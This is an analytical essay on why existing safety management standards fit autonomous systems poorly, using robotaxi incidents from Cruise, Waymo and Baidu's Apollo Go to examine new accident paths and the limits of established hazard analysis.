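# Why existing safety management standards struggle with autonomous systems

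## What do safety standards require, and what do they take for granted?

Safety standards for road vehicles, trains, aircraft and ships are agreed documents that set out how engineers and operators must look for the ways a system could hurt people, reduce the danger, and show others that they have done so. Most developed around machines whose behaviour a designer could specify in advance and whose operation a driver, pilot or controller supervised. Autonomous systems fit that pattern badly because they make safety-relevant decisions while running, without a person directing each one.

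The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a British professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), works on that mismatch. On SCSC's web page *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, the group says that current safety management practices and standards do not adequately address autonomy. It says that autonomous systems can introduce many new paths to accidents, and that it may not be practical to analyse their technologies adequately with accepted practice. It adds that the underlying challenges look similar across domains, so common approaches will probably be possible. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise calls two of the main automotive safety standards insufficient for the levels of automation at which the system, not a person, does the driving.

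The group calls the new paths "clear", but says only that analysis "may" be impractical and that the challenges "appear" similar. All three claims can be tested against standards, experiments and accident investigations. If investigators kept finding that accidents with autonomous systems followed sequences already on the older hazard lists, the claim about new paths would be overstated. If established methods could find the new sequences with a reasonable amount of effort, the concern about analysis would be unfounded. If remedies that worked on the road regularly failed at sea, the hope of common approaches would be unfounded too. In an earlier version of the statement, in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, Alexander (2018) asked for ways to make such systems "demonstrably safe". The current text regrettably omits "demonstrably", even though most of what a safety standard requires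 is a demonstration of safety.

### The process the standards share

Engineers in different industries use different terms but follow roughly the same sequence: define the system and its surroundings, identify hazards, estimate risk, set requirements, gather evidence, argue that the system is safe, and monitor it in service. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), usually called Defence Standard 00-056, covers every step in numbered clauses. The air brake of an ordinary passenger train illustrates what the clauses mean in practice. Compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, and the brakes go on when the driver lets air out or the pipe breaks.

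The first step is to define the system, because every later step depends on where its boundary lies. The Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements, possibly including people and procedures, that work together in a defined operating environment. The brake system therefore includes the driver's handling of the brake and the depot's inspection rules, as well as the pipe, valves, cylinders and pads. Its environment includes the gradients on the line, the weight of the passengers, and adhesion, which is the grip between wheel and rail. iTeh's *Railway applications*, a catalogue summary of a draft standard for urban rail brakes, lists adhesion, stopping distance and loading among the performance criteria.

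Next, engineers search for hazards. The Ministry of Defence defines a hazard as any item, event, activity or situation with the potential to cause harm, and describes it as an intermediate state, short of an accident. For example, a train failing to slow when the driver brakes is a hazard. The cause might be a closed valve between two coaches, worn pads, or wet leaves on the rail, and an accident follows only if there is something ahead to hit or a curve too tight for the speed. The chain from cause to harm is called an accident path. Contractors must search for hazards systematically, a process known as hazard analysis, and may choose their method if they justify it. They must consider human factors, cyber security and the unwanted effects of functions that are working normally. They record the hazards they find in a hazard log, which they keep up to date throughout the contract.

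Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) defines it similarly in *Risk*, as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents and the severity of the harm. An engineer can put a number on the likelihood for a long-established type of brake valve, because the maker has failure rates and the railway has years of records. Where nobody can quantify the likelihood, the Ministry of Defence accepts a justified qualitative estimate. British practice then sorts risks into three bands. For broadly acceptable risks, following good practice is enough. Other risks are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Intolerable risks must be reduced whatever the cost.

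Safety requirements come from the hazards. One requirement for the brake will be that a fully loaded train stops from a stated speed within a stated distance on poor rail. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1302/2014* (2014), which covers locomotives and passenger trains, puts the functional requirements for braking and the safety requirements under separate headings. This separation is useful because a brake that stops the train within the right distance every time it works may still fail too often.

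An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function, based on the risk it carries. These grades are called SIL in general industry, ASIL in cars and DAL in aviation. A train's brake controller, whose failure could kill many passengers, needs more independent checking and stronger evidence than the controller for the carriage lights. The Ministry of Defence requires a minimum integrity or a maximum probability of failure for each safety function, but it imposes no grading scheme and prefers contractors to use a civil one.

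Then the engineers must show that the brake meets its requirements. The Ministry of Defence prefers tests, so test crews would stop the train from full speed on a wet rail, and again with the brake on one coach out of action. The Ministry accepts analysis where testing cannot show that a requirement is met, such as a limit on how often a part may fail. Contractors must also do work "capable of detecting counter-evidence", which rules out a programme of tests that the brake could not fail.

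All this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For the brake, the top claim might be that the train can stop short of danger anywhere on its route. Narrower claims about valves, pads, drivers and depots support it, each with test results or records attached. In British defence work, only the accountable person, someone with the power to take executive decisions about safety, can judge whether the risk is acceptable. The Ministry of Defence treats the safety case as support for that judgement.

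The process continues after the train enters service. The contractor collects data on use, defects, human errors and near misses, and compares them with the predictions in the safety case. If trains overrun platforms every November more often than predicted, the safety argument was wrong, and somebody has to change the brake, the operating rules or the claim. An organisation's safety management system is the set of arrangements it uses to keep finding, controlling and reviewing risk beyond any single project.

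### Three kinds of document

Safety standards differ in what they govern. Functional safety standards cover equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes IEC 61508 as the template for many industry-specific standards, and ISO 26262, for cars, as one of the best-known standards derived from it. EN 50126 addresses similar concerns for railways. Software standards are narrower. DO-178C, for airborne software, sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018), in *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, adopted this model for the SASWG's own guidance. Other documents cover how an organisation manages safety: Defence Standard 00-056, Annex 19 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO),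 and the International Safety Management (ISM) Code for ships.

| Domain | Document | What it chiefly governs |
|---|---|---|
| Industry in general | IEC 61508 | Functional safety |
| Road | ISO 26262 | Functional safety |
| Rail | EN 50126 | Functional safety |
| Air | DO-178C | Software |
| Air | ICAO Annex 19 | Managing safety in an organisation |
| Sea | ISM Code | Managing safety in an organisation |
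| Defence | Defence Standard 00-056 | Managing safety in an organisation |

On the train, a functional safety standard would apply to an electronic brake controller, a software standard to the code inside it, and a management standard to the company that runs the depot and investigates the overruns. These categories overlap. Defence Standard 00-056 has a long chapter on engineering alongside chapters on management and service, and the Ministry of Defence encourages contractors to use ISO 26262 or DO-178 to meet parts of it. This borrowing gives some early support to the SASWG's view that domains have much in common, though a procedure shared by several domains may not fail in the same places in each.

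### Autonomous or merely automatic?

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) first defines an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. London's Docklands Light Railway meets this definition, as do other driverless trains with good safety records. But barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so these trains rarely encounter anything their designers did not expect. The paper therefore refines the definition to focus on systems that operate in complex, changing or only partly observable surroundings and pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified. One such objective is "Drive from York to London", which leaves a human driver to work out the details on the way.

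Features like these could be used to separate autonomous systems from automatic ones. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* come close to doing this, reserving "autonomy" for cases with an open environment, a very large range of options and considerable uncertainty about the situation or the right action. Even there, the guidance depends on the particular challenge, whatever the system is called.

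The SASWG declines to distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones. Alexander and colleagues call the distinction "not useful" and say that the group cares about systems for which it is currently hard to make a convincing safety argument. Their worked example is a medical imaging system in which a neural network looks at a scan and returns one of three answers: take another image, treat the patient, or give the all-clear. The network stays fixed after training, so the same image always produces the same answer, which makes the system automatic in the everyday sense. It still raises the problems the group cares about, because the network learned its rule from data and because no answer is safe by default. A needless treatment has serious side effects, a false all-clear leaves disease untreated, and a needless repeat scan can delay treatment. By contrast, a train brake usually has a safe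 default, which is to stop the train.

SCSC (2022) kept the same policy in the third version of its guidance, preferring examples to debates about definitions, which it expected to be long and uninformative. This makes it harder for a regulator to decide which products fall under a rule, because that requires a boundary, and what is "hard to argue for" changes as engineers learn. The policy still seems right for finding out where standards fail, because most definitions would class the Docklands trains as autonomous even though they cause little trouble, and some would class the scanner as automatic even though it causes a lot.

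### Four assumptions

The common process rarely mentions a driver or a fixed design explicitly, and McDermid and colleagues insist that autonomy does not overturn established safety concepts. Engineers must still look for single points of failure, for example, whether or not a vehicle has a driver. The SASWG agrees at least in part, since it intends its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) to supplement an organisation's existing safety management system. The problems lie in the assumptions behind particular clauses and definitions. Their wording matters because, as Koopman and Widen point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a company that wants to comply cheaply has a strong incentive to read a definition as narrowly as it can.

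The clearest assumption is that somebody can specify the right behaviour. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. Koopman and Widen observe that a system which carries out its design intent perfectly therefore counts as safe. This causes little trouble for a brake, because its design intent can be stated in a few sentences. But the definition does not cover dangers that arise from gaps in the design intent itself. ISO 21448, a companion standard for cars, addresses these with the term "functional insufficiency", which means a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken.

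Defence Standard 00-056 avoids this problem because it defines hazard more widely, but it depends on specification in another way. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to validate that their safety requirements are complete and consistent, and to trace each one back to its source and forward to evidence that they have met it. According to notes to the same clauses, it might be impossible to trace a requirement into the implementation with machine learning, where software gets its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. Contractors must then offer "alternative arguments", but the notes do not describe what a good one would look like. The 2023 standard's acknowledgement of the difficulty softens the SASWG's verdict a little, but contractors still have to resolve it themselves.

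A second assumption is that the environment has known limits. This is part of the definition of a safety case, which covers "a given application in a given environment". UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, took that definition from the British defence standard. Car makers express the limits as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work: certain roads, certain speeds, no heavy snow. Limits are not a problem in themselves, and the brake has them too, but writing them down does not keep a machine within them. Koopman and Widen note that the older approach often leaves that job to human judgement, as when a pilot refuses to fly into extreme weather. Without a pilot, the system itself must recognise when conditions have gone beyond what its designers planned for, including conditions they never thought to list.

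Safety has thus depended on a competent person in charge, which could mean either the person accountable for a system or the person operating it. The Ministry of Defence makes a nominated person accountable for the risk to life of every system under its standard. Autonomy leaves that role in place but removes the operator, whom ISO 26262 takes into account when grading risk. Engineers set an ASIL from the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to the situation, and controllability, which is roughly the chance that the driver or someone else can still avert the harm. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for a vehicle with no crew. An assessor could give it the worst value throughout, which would raise many ASILs. That would account for the loss of a driver who can step in when equipment fails, but not for the loss of everything else the driver did, such as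 noticing smoke ahead and taking another road.

Other documents rely on the operator less explicitly. The draft urban brake standard in iTeh's catalogue covers systems for driver vigilance, which have no purpose without a driver. Defence contractors may have to write a command summary, a short version of the safety case that sets out assumptions and limits for the officer or manager who runs the system from day to day. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) distinguishes between accepting risks from technical systems on the railway and accepting operational risks. This division is sensible when staff make the operational decisions, but it is harder to apply when the technical system also makes them.

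The last assumption is that designs change slowly. No clause quite states it, but the work required for each change implies it. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor must update the hazard analysis as necessary for all changes, keep the safety case valid, and record the exact build of every item delivered. Where the contract includes support, a safety committee approves changes in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) similarly ties risk evaluation on the railway to new material or a change in operating conditions that brings new risks, and ERA describes the assessment as applying to technical, operational or organisational changes. This process suits infrequent changes, such as a new brake pad every few years, but Alexander and colleagues expect the software of autonomous systems to change far more often than aircraft software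 does now.

Koopman and Widen describe a practice in the car industry that reflects the same assumption. A vehicle is presumed safe when it goes into series production, and any safety defect found afterwards is attributed to a faulty development or manufacturing process. This treats updates as repairs, but for a vehicle that will keep meeting objects and events its developers did not foresee, they are part of normal operation, and each one changes the system that the safety case described. The Ministry of Defence allows for fast development cycles in a note, which says that managing change in them needs "greater emphasis to preserve safety". The Ministry also admits that contractors must weigh the cost of revising the safety documents against the loss of accuracy if they leave them alone. That choice comes up every few years with a brake, but it would come up 26 times a year for a team that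 released new driving software every fortnight.

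## What new routes to an accident does autonomy open?

Whether autonomy opens "many new paths to accidents", as SCSC (2018) claimed, depends on what counts as new. According to Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, a machine's decision may create an accident path that would not exist with a person in control, or it may add a new cause to a hazard that engineers already know. They illustrate the first with an office robot that does not account for the danger of blind corners or water on the floor, and the second with a robot that fails to detect a transparent door. People also walk into glass doors, but the robot does so because its laser beam does not return to the sensor.

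Whether a path to an accident counts as new depends partly on how it is described. A porter pushing a trolley can also hit someone at a blind corner, so the robot's collision is a new path only if the description includes why the robot did not slow down. If engineers describe accidents by their outcome, autonomy adds almost nothing to the list, because people already collide with things, block roads and give the wrong dose. The accidents look much less familiar when described as sequences of events. Sequences are also a fairer way to test the SASWG's claim, because engineers put their protective measures at points within them.

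### How a decision enters the accident path

Osborne and colleagues treat every system as an agent that repeatedly senses its surroundings, builds an understanding of them, decides what to do and acts. Suppose a driverless shuttle comes to a roundabout. Cameras and other sensors collect data, software turns the data into a model of the surroundings that includes a cyclist on the right, more software decides whether to enter or wait, and the motor or the brakes carry out the decision. Engineers place checks, called barriers, between these stages to stop an error at one stage from causing an accident.

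A human driver interprets the situation and decides what to do. Conventional software still relies largely on human decisions, because a designer writes its rules beforehand and a person usually supervises the result. Safety engineers could therefore treat bad decisions mainly as a matter of human factors and address them through training, procedures and supervision. Osborne and colleagues argue that without a person, safe decision-making becomes a purely technical problem, which the safety process has never had to handle so explicitly. They make an exception for controlled environments such as automated passenger railways, where they think the classical techniques are still reasonable.

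A University of York guide builds on this model. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe a hazardous scenario in three parts: what the system is doing, the relevant state of its environment, and the decision it makes. A car approaches a roundabout, there is a cyclist on it to the right, and the car enters. To find such scenarios, an analyst compares the real state of the world with the state recorded in the system's own model and works through every option. The results for an indoor robot with an object in its path look like this:

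| Option | Robot has detected the object | Robot has not detected the object |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision |
| Change path | Safe | Not possible |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction |

Only one of the eight cells is safe. Detecting the object is not enough, because the robot can still make a bad decision. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example: an insulin pump correctly detects that a patient's blood sugar has risen but does not change the dose. For this reason, they leave the system's internal model of the situation out of the definition of a hazardous scenario, and treat an incorrect model as one possible cause of a harmful decision. Stopping is not always safe either, which is important on public roads.

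Hawkins and colleagues model one system and its encounters with whatever is around it, leaving aside the extra problems of several autonomous systems working together. A model of one system and one decision can describe a robotaxi hitting a bus, but not a hundred robotaxis stopping on the same evening, when each stop, taken alone, might be just what the designers intended.

### A wrong picture of the world

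In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, drove into the back of an articulated bus it was following in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen report that the robotaxi detected both halves of the bus, which were joined by a pivot. But its tracking system, the software that follows each object from one moment to the next, kept track of the front half and ignored the rear.

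In the York model's terms, sensing worked but understanding failed. The decision software could do little about it, because it has no second view of the street and has to treat the picture of the world it receives as true. If that picture places the rear of a bus several metres further ahead than it really is, a vehicle that keeps a normal distance from the pictured bus will hit the real one. The decision software could still get a perfect result when tested by itself.

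Running into the vehicle in front is one of the oldest hazards on the road, but here it had a new cause. Drivers hit buses because they are tired, too close or looking at a phone, and it is hard to imagine one who sees the back of a bus and proceeds as if it were not there. Rest, warnings and fines do not prevent this kind of error. A more detailed description of the surroundings might have. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a list of what a robot may meet should give the material of a door, since some sensors cannot detect translucent ones. By the same reasoning, a list for robotaxis should specify that some buses bend. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse, and there is no rule for telling in advance which details will matter.

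A system can also hurt people by reacting to a hazard that isn't there. Hawkins and colleagues mention unexpected lighting that leads a system to detect "phantom objects", and Osborne and colleagues describe a shuttle that stops at an empty roundabout. If the shuttle brakes hard enough, the car behind may run into it. Making the software quicker to register a faint cyclist will probably also make it quicker to register one who doesn't exist.

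### A harmful decision after the first collision

Cruise's more serious accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023 and had two parts. In the first, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Koopman and Widen think the robotaxi could arguably have driven more defensively and perhaps avoided the impact, but their criticism does not depend on this.

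The second part began with the robotaxi stationary. It had lost track of the pedestrian underneath it. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian, and stopped with the person pinned almost entirely under its rear.

Koopman and Widen report that the company tried to portray the accident as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. That is a fair description of the initial collision, but not of the robotaxi moving off afterwards. Few engineers would think of a pedestrian being knocked sideways into the robotaxi's path by another car, and a human driver in the same lane might well have hit the person too. But any robotaxi that strikes a pedestrian, for any reason, may then be stationary with a person nearby whom its sensors cannot see. Every hazard list for a road vehicle includes striking a pedestrian, and the question of what the vehicle should do next follows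 directly from it. Koopman and Widen call moving off without first locating the injured person "highly problematic", which seems too mild a criticism.

Drivers commonly pull over after a minor bump because moving out of traffic protects everybody. Here, the same manoeuvre caused the worst part of the harm because the environment had changed and the vehicle's model did not reflect the change. This comes closer to a new route to an accident than the bus crash does, because designers would normally count pulling over as a safety measure, and there was no human driver to act as a barrier by getting out and looking.

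Once an analyst thinks to look past the first impact, the York form for hazardous scenarios can easily describe the event, in which a vehicle that has stopped after a collision pulls over with a person underneath it. An analysis that ends each path at the moment of collision will miss this event.

### A situation nobody wrote down

Robotaxis have also driven into closed areas. Koopman and Widen list several such incidents. One robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, and others dragged downed power lines or yellow tape from an emergency scene down the street.

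The case of the fresh concrete is the most instructive of these, although nobody seems to have been hurt. Fresh concrete is flat, grey and free of obstacles. A system that looks for a clear surface and for objects to avoid can correctly detect a clear surface with no objects on it, and still be wrong about whether it may drive there. A person knows what the workers are doing and what their barriers are for. Emergency tape shows the same problem more clearly, because it weighs almost nothing and would not stop a car. Its only purpose is to tell people to keep out, and a requirement to avoid collisions with solid objects does not cover that.

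These streets were not obviously outside the operational design domain. Building work, fallen cables and fire scenes are part of a city, and a company that offers taxi rides there has undertaken to deal with them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can write an exhaustive specification of the scenarios in an open environment such as an urban street. Some scenarios inside the declared domain will therefore be missing from the analysis, and nobody will have designed a protection against them. The boundary of the domain can also be unclear, as in Hawkins and colleagues' example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, on a day when rain gradually turns to sleet and then to snow.

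This kind of failure differs from breaking a known rule. Another robotaxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck crossing on red with its siren and lights on, injuring a passenger. Koopman and Widen point out that road rules required the robotaxi to give way. The designers had access to that requirement, but the robotaxi did not meet it.

A requirement can also be wrong. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, handled a recall of a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The cars broke the law by doing what their designers intended, so the danger came from a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. Closed roads are also a case of functional insufficiency, because the vehicle and its sensors work but the specification doesn't cover wet concrete.

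### A protective stop in the wrong place

When an autonomous vehicle cannot continue safely, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that often means stopping. Stopping usually works on a railway because signals keep other trains away from the stopped train. A street has no such protection, and other people may urgently need the space.

Robotaxis have repeatedly obstructed San Francisco's emergency services. Koopman and Widen describe how this typically happens. A robotaxi encounters a situation it cannot handle, such as the area around a fire, and immobilises itself to reduce the risk of a crash. It is then in the way of a fire engine or an ambulance, and crew members have to attend to the car instead of the emergency. The city's responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later put the number at 74.

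Those figures show that the problem recurred, but they have limits. The reports come from the people whom the vehicles obstructed and cover more than one kind of interference, and Koopman and Widen say that nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person. Human drivers also block fire engines, but the figures don't include how often. Eleven of the 74 incidents took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country. That concentration may simply reflect the number of emergency calls there, but obstruction does the most damage in such a place.

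The person at risk in this sequence may be a patient several streets away who never sees the robotaxi. The car has hit nothing and has behaved as designed. Koopman and Widen observe that current safety terminology focuses on vehicle behavior and crashes, so this type of loss is not its main concern. Of the mechanisms seen on the road so far, this is probably the best candidate for a new path to an accident rather than just a new cause.

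It is also hard to write a simple rule for what a vehicle should do when it is in difficulty. The Cruise vehicle that dragged the pedestrian caused harm by clearing the lane, and the vehicles in front of the fire engines caused harm by staying where they were. "Always stop" and "always pull over" are therefore both unsafe, and the right choice depends on facts that a vehicle in difficulty may struggle to establish. Hawkins and colleagues describe a middle course, in which a passenger shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors continues at low speed until it can let its passengers out somewhere safe. This requires the remaining sensors to be good enough for the journey, and it would not have helped a person trapped under the vehicle.

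### One cause, many vehicles

A single stopped robotaxi is a nuisance, but an emergency crew can usually drive round it. The danger is greater when one cause stops many vehicles at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

A power cut can put out the traffic lights and weaken the phone network across a whole district, so vehicles of one design meet the same unusual conditions within minutes of each other. Koopman and Widen describe an early sign of this problem, in which a concert overloaded the cellular network and a group of robotaxis became stranded on a street unrelated to the concert. In 2024, they asked what would happen if an earthquake or some other shared failure cut communications or the power to traffic signals. In December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco brought many of Waymo's robotaxis to a halt and snarled traffic.

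The largest known case happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 and involved cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Police began to receive reports of cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A preliminary police investigation put the number of cars at more than 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Baidu runs hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so this was a considerable share of the fleet.

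During a robotaxi outage in Wuhan, one passenger's car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told help was on its way, and then opened the door and left. Others were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some people were inside for nearly two hours, according to local media quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. In 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report on the later return of the service, a passenger says that SOS calls were cut off and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts.

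Police said that nobody was injured. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the event, mentions several rear-end collisions by following vehicles that could not swerve in time. Both statements can be true. If the collisions happened, a shared fault led to a protective stop in a fast lane, which led to a crash from behind.

The cause of the stoppage is much less certain. The police cited a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and Baidu did not immediately comment. Two days later, TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported industry analysts' view that abnormal cloud communication or a weakness in the algorithms might have triggered a "safe stop". By July, the commentary on 凤凰网 stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this had set off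 a "minimum risk" strategy. In August, the same outlet's news report called the event a cloud system fault, citing only earlier reports. The explanation is plausible, but the later reports stated it more confidently without adding evidence. The simultaneous stop strongly suggests a shared cause, but a faulty software update or an expired credential could also stop a hundred cars at once.

Without waiting for a full public explanation, the Chinese authorities suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions with no human fallback, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Apollo Go stopped taking passengers anywhere in Wuhan on 1 April and was back in three districts by 3 August. In the meantime, according to the July commentary, officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard that would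 require driving systems to cope on their own when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. This fits the theory of a lost connection, though regulators might well want such a rule whatever had happened in Wuhan.

A shared cause can strand many vehicles at once, even if each vehicle stops no more often than it would otherwise. Suppose that each of 100 robotaxis stops in traffic for one hour a year, at random and independently of the others. Two or more would be stranded at the same time for only about half an hour a year, so a single recovery team would nearly always be enough. Now suppose that all 100 stop during the same hour. Each vehicle is still stranded for one hour a year, but the recovery team is needed in 100 places, and the cars block each other's way around. The operator could reasonably promise staff within five minutes if the stops were independent, but could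 not keep that promise if they all happened at once.

Hawkins and colleagues note that identical spare components within a system share the same limits, so they fail together when they receive the same inputs, and a second copy adds little protection. A robotaxi fleet resembles a set of identical components spread over a city. The same problem could arise in a hospital. One of their examples is an insulin pump that loses contact with the hospital's patient records and is not allowed to change its dose until the link returns or a member of staff steps in. This design is cautious for one patient, but if every pump in an intensive care unit depended on the same records system, a network failure would require a nurse at every bed at once.

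### Encounters between separately designed systems

The examples so far each involved robotaxis from one company, along with human drivers, pedestrians, passengers and fire crews. Accidents could also arise when systems from different makers meet. Koopman and Widen argue that safety has a wider scope once the driver is gone, partly because an autonomous system can become part of an ad hoc "system of systems", a collection of people and machines that nobody designed as a whole.

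For example, one company's car might stop because another company's car ahead is behaving oddly, when that car is only waiting for the first to pass. Two human drivers would settle this with a wave. Each company could have tested its car thoroughly against human drivers and found no problem, and neither would have a reason to test against the other's current software, which may change within weeks.

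So far this is only a prediction. The incidents above can all be explained without it, and the rear-end collisions in Wuhan are evidence for it only if some of the cars behind were also autonomous. Good evidence would be an accident in which both systems behaved as their designers intended and replacing either one with a competent human driver would have prevented the harm. The prediction should still be taken seriously because several companies already run robotaxis in the same Chinese cities.

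### How much of this is new?

Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make every type of mistake on their list. Most of the mechanisms also have precedents in simpler machines.

| Mechanism | Precedent | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the world | Drivers who misjudge the traffic ahead | The error can have a trigger that would not confuse a person |
| Harmful decision after a first event | Drivers who move off with somebody under the car | Nobody on board has the job of getting out to look |
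| Unforeseen situation | Drivers who follow a satellite navigator onto a closed road | The designer must anticipate what the driver used to work out on the spot |
| Protective stop | Lifts that halt between floors | The stop happens in a space that other people need |
| One cause, many vehicles | Power cuts that stop every lift in a district | Vehicles that used to fail one by one can fail together |

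The precedents weaken any claim that autonomy has created new kinds of harm, but they do less to weaken the claim that it opens new routes to an accident. A lift that stops between floors traps the people inside it, and engineers have long provided for that with alarms and rescue procedures. A robotaxi that stops on a ring road also endangers the people behind it, and rescuers have to cross live traffic to reach it. Alarms and rescue procedures cover only part of that sequence of events. McDermid and colleagues see a particular need for additional methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

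Koopman and Widen stretch the idea further by counting it as a safety problem that robotaxis may draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer per mile than cars driven by people. They may be right about the effect on total deaths. But this shift is not an accident path, because no particular crash would include it as a step, and a hazard analysis of the vehicle is the wrong place to look for it.

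The evidence is weakest on frequency. Seventy-four reports from one city cannot support a rate without the distance driven and a comparable count for human drivers. Waymo and Cruise have instead presented their vehicles as safer overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen object that a comparable baseline for human driving is difficult to establish. Even if the companies are right, the SASWG's claim can also be right, because a fleet can have fewer accidents in total while a larger share of them happen in ways nobody had planned for.

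The effect of scale is easier to judge, both from the stop signs and from Wuhan. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, each according to habit and mood. When a company puts the same habit into its software, every car with that software will roll through at speeds up to the same 5.6 miles per hour. A decision by a few engineers then has the same effect as thousands of individual lapses, without the variation that might partly cancel them out. But the company can also remove the habit from the whole fleet with one correction, which nobody has managed with human drivers.

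That correction depends on somebody noticing the problem first. A rule about stop signs is easy to find because anyone can reproduce the behaviour at the next junction. Other problems show up only as a pattern. Koopman and Widen describe a US investigation of a human-supervised driving automation system that kept colliding with emergency vehicles at the roadside. The investigation eventually covered at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall was based on a common theme, which was that the system did not keep itself within the conditions it was designed for and did too little to make sure its driver was watching the road. The recall did not identify a specific fault that an engineer could reproduce.

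## Why do established hazard analyses miss these routes?

In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis after one drove into a flooded road. The company reported a dangerous behaviour but no broken part, so the case is a good test of the methods engineers use to search for hazards before a system enters service. Four are in common use: failure modes and effects analysis, fault tree analysis, the guide words of a hazard and operability study, and the risk assessment in ISO 26262. The first three predate driverless cars by decades.

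### The flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo described the event in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's whole description of the defect is that on faster roads its vehicles "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water. The company left the boxes for the cause and the part number empty. It estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

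The flood carried the car into San Antonio's Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI (2026), an American television station. On 4 April, another empty Waymo had become stuck in high water elsewhere in the city. Nobody was hurt either time.

On the day of the second incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and revised maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This was an interim measure, and NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May to send an amended report describing the final remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Cars kept getting caught in floods, and by 25 May Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It paused service again in San Francisco in November, as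 Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

Waymo does not say in the filing which hazard analyses it had carried out beforehand. The case can therefore show what each method can find, but not how well Waymo's engineers used any of them.

### Which part failed?

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. An engineer lists every component and each way it could fail, then traces the effect of each failure, first on the surrounding parts and then on the whole system. The engineer also notes how someone would detect each failure, and often scores the failures so that the team can deal with the worst ones first. For a train brake, one entry might cover a valve between two coaches that sticks closed. The coaches behind it would not brake, and a test before departure should reveal the problem.

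A few rows for a robotaxi approaching a flood might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect at a flooded road | What happened on 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Miss the water | Car enters at full speed | The car detected the water |
| Brakes | Do not respond | Car enters at full speed | The car slowed down |
| Driving computer | Shuts down | Car depends on a backup to stop it | Waymo reported no such fault |

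These rows are worth including because any of the failures could kill someone, but none of them describes the car that ended up in the creek.

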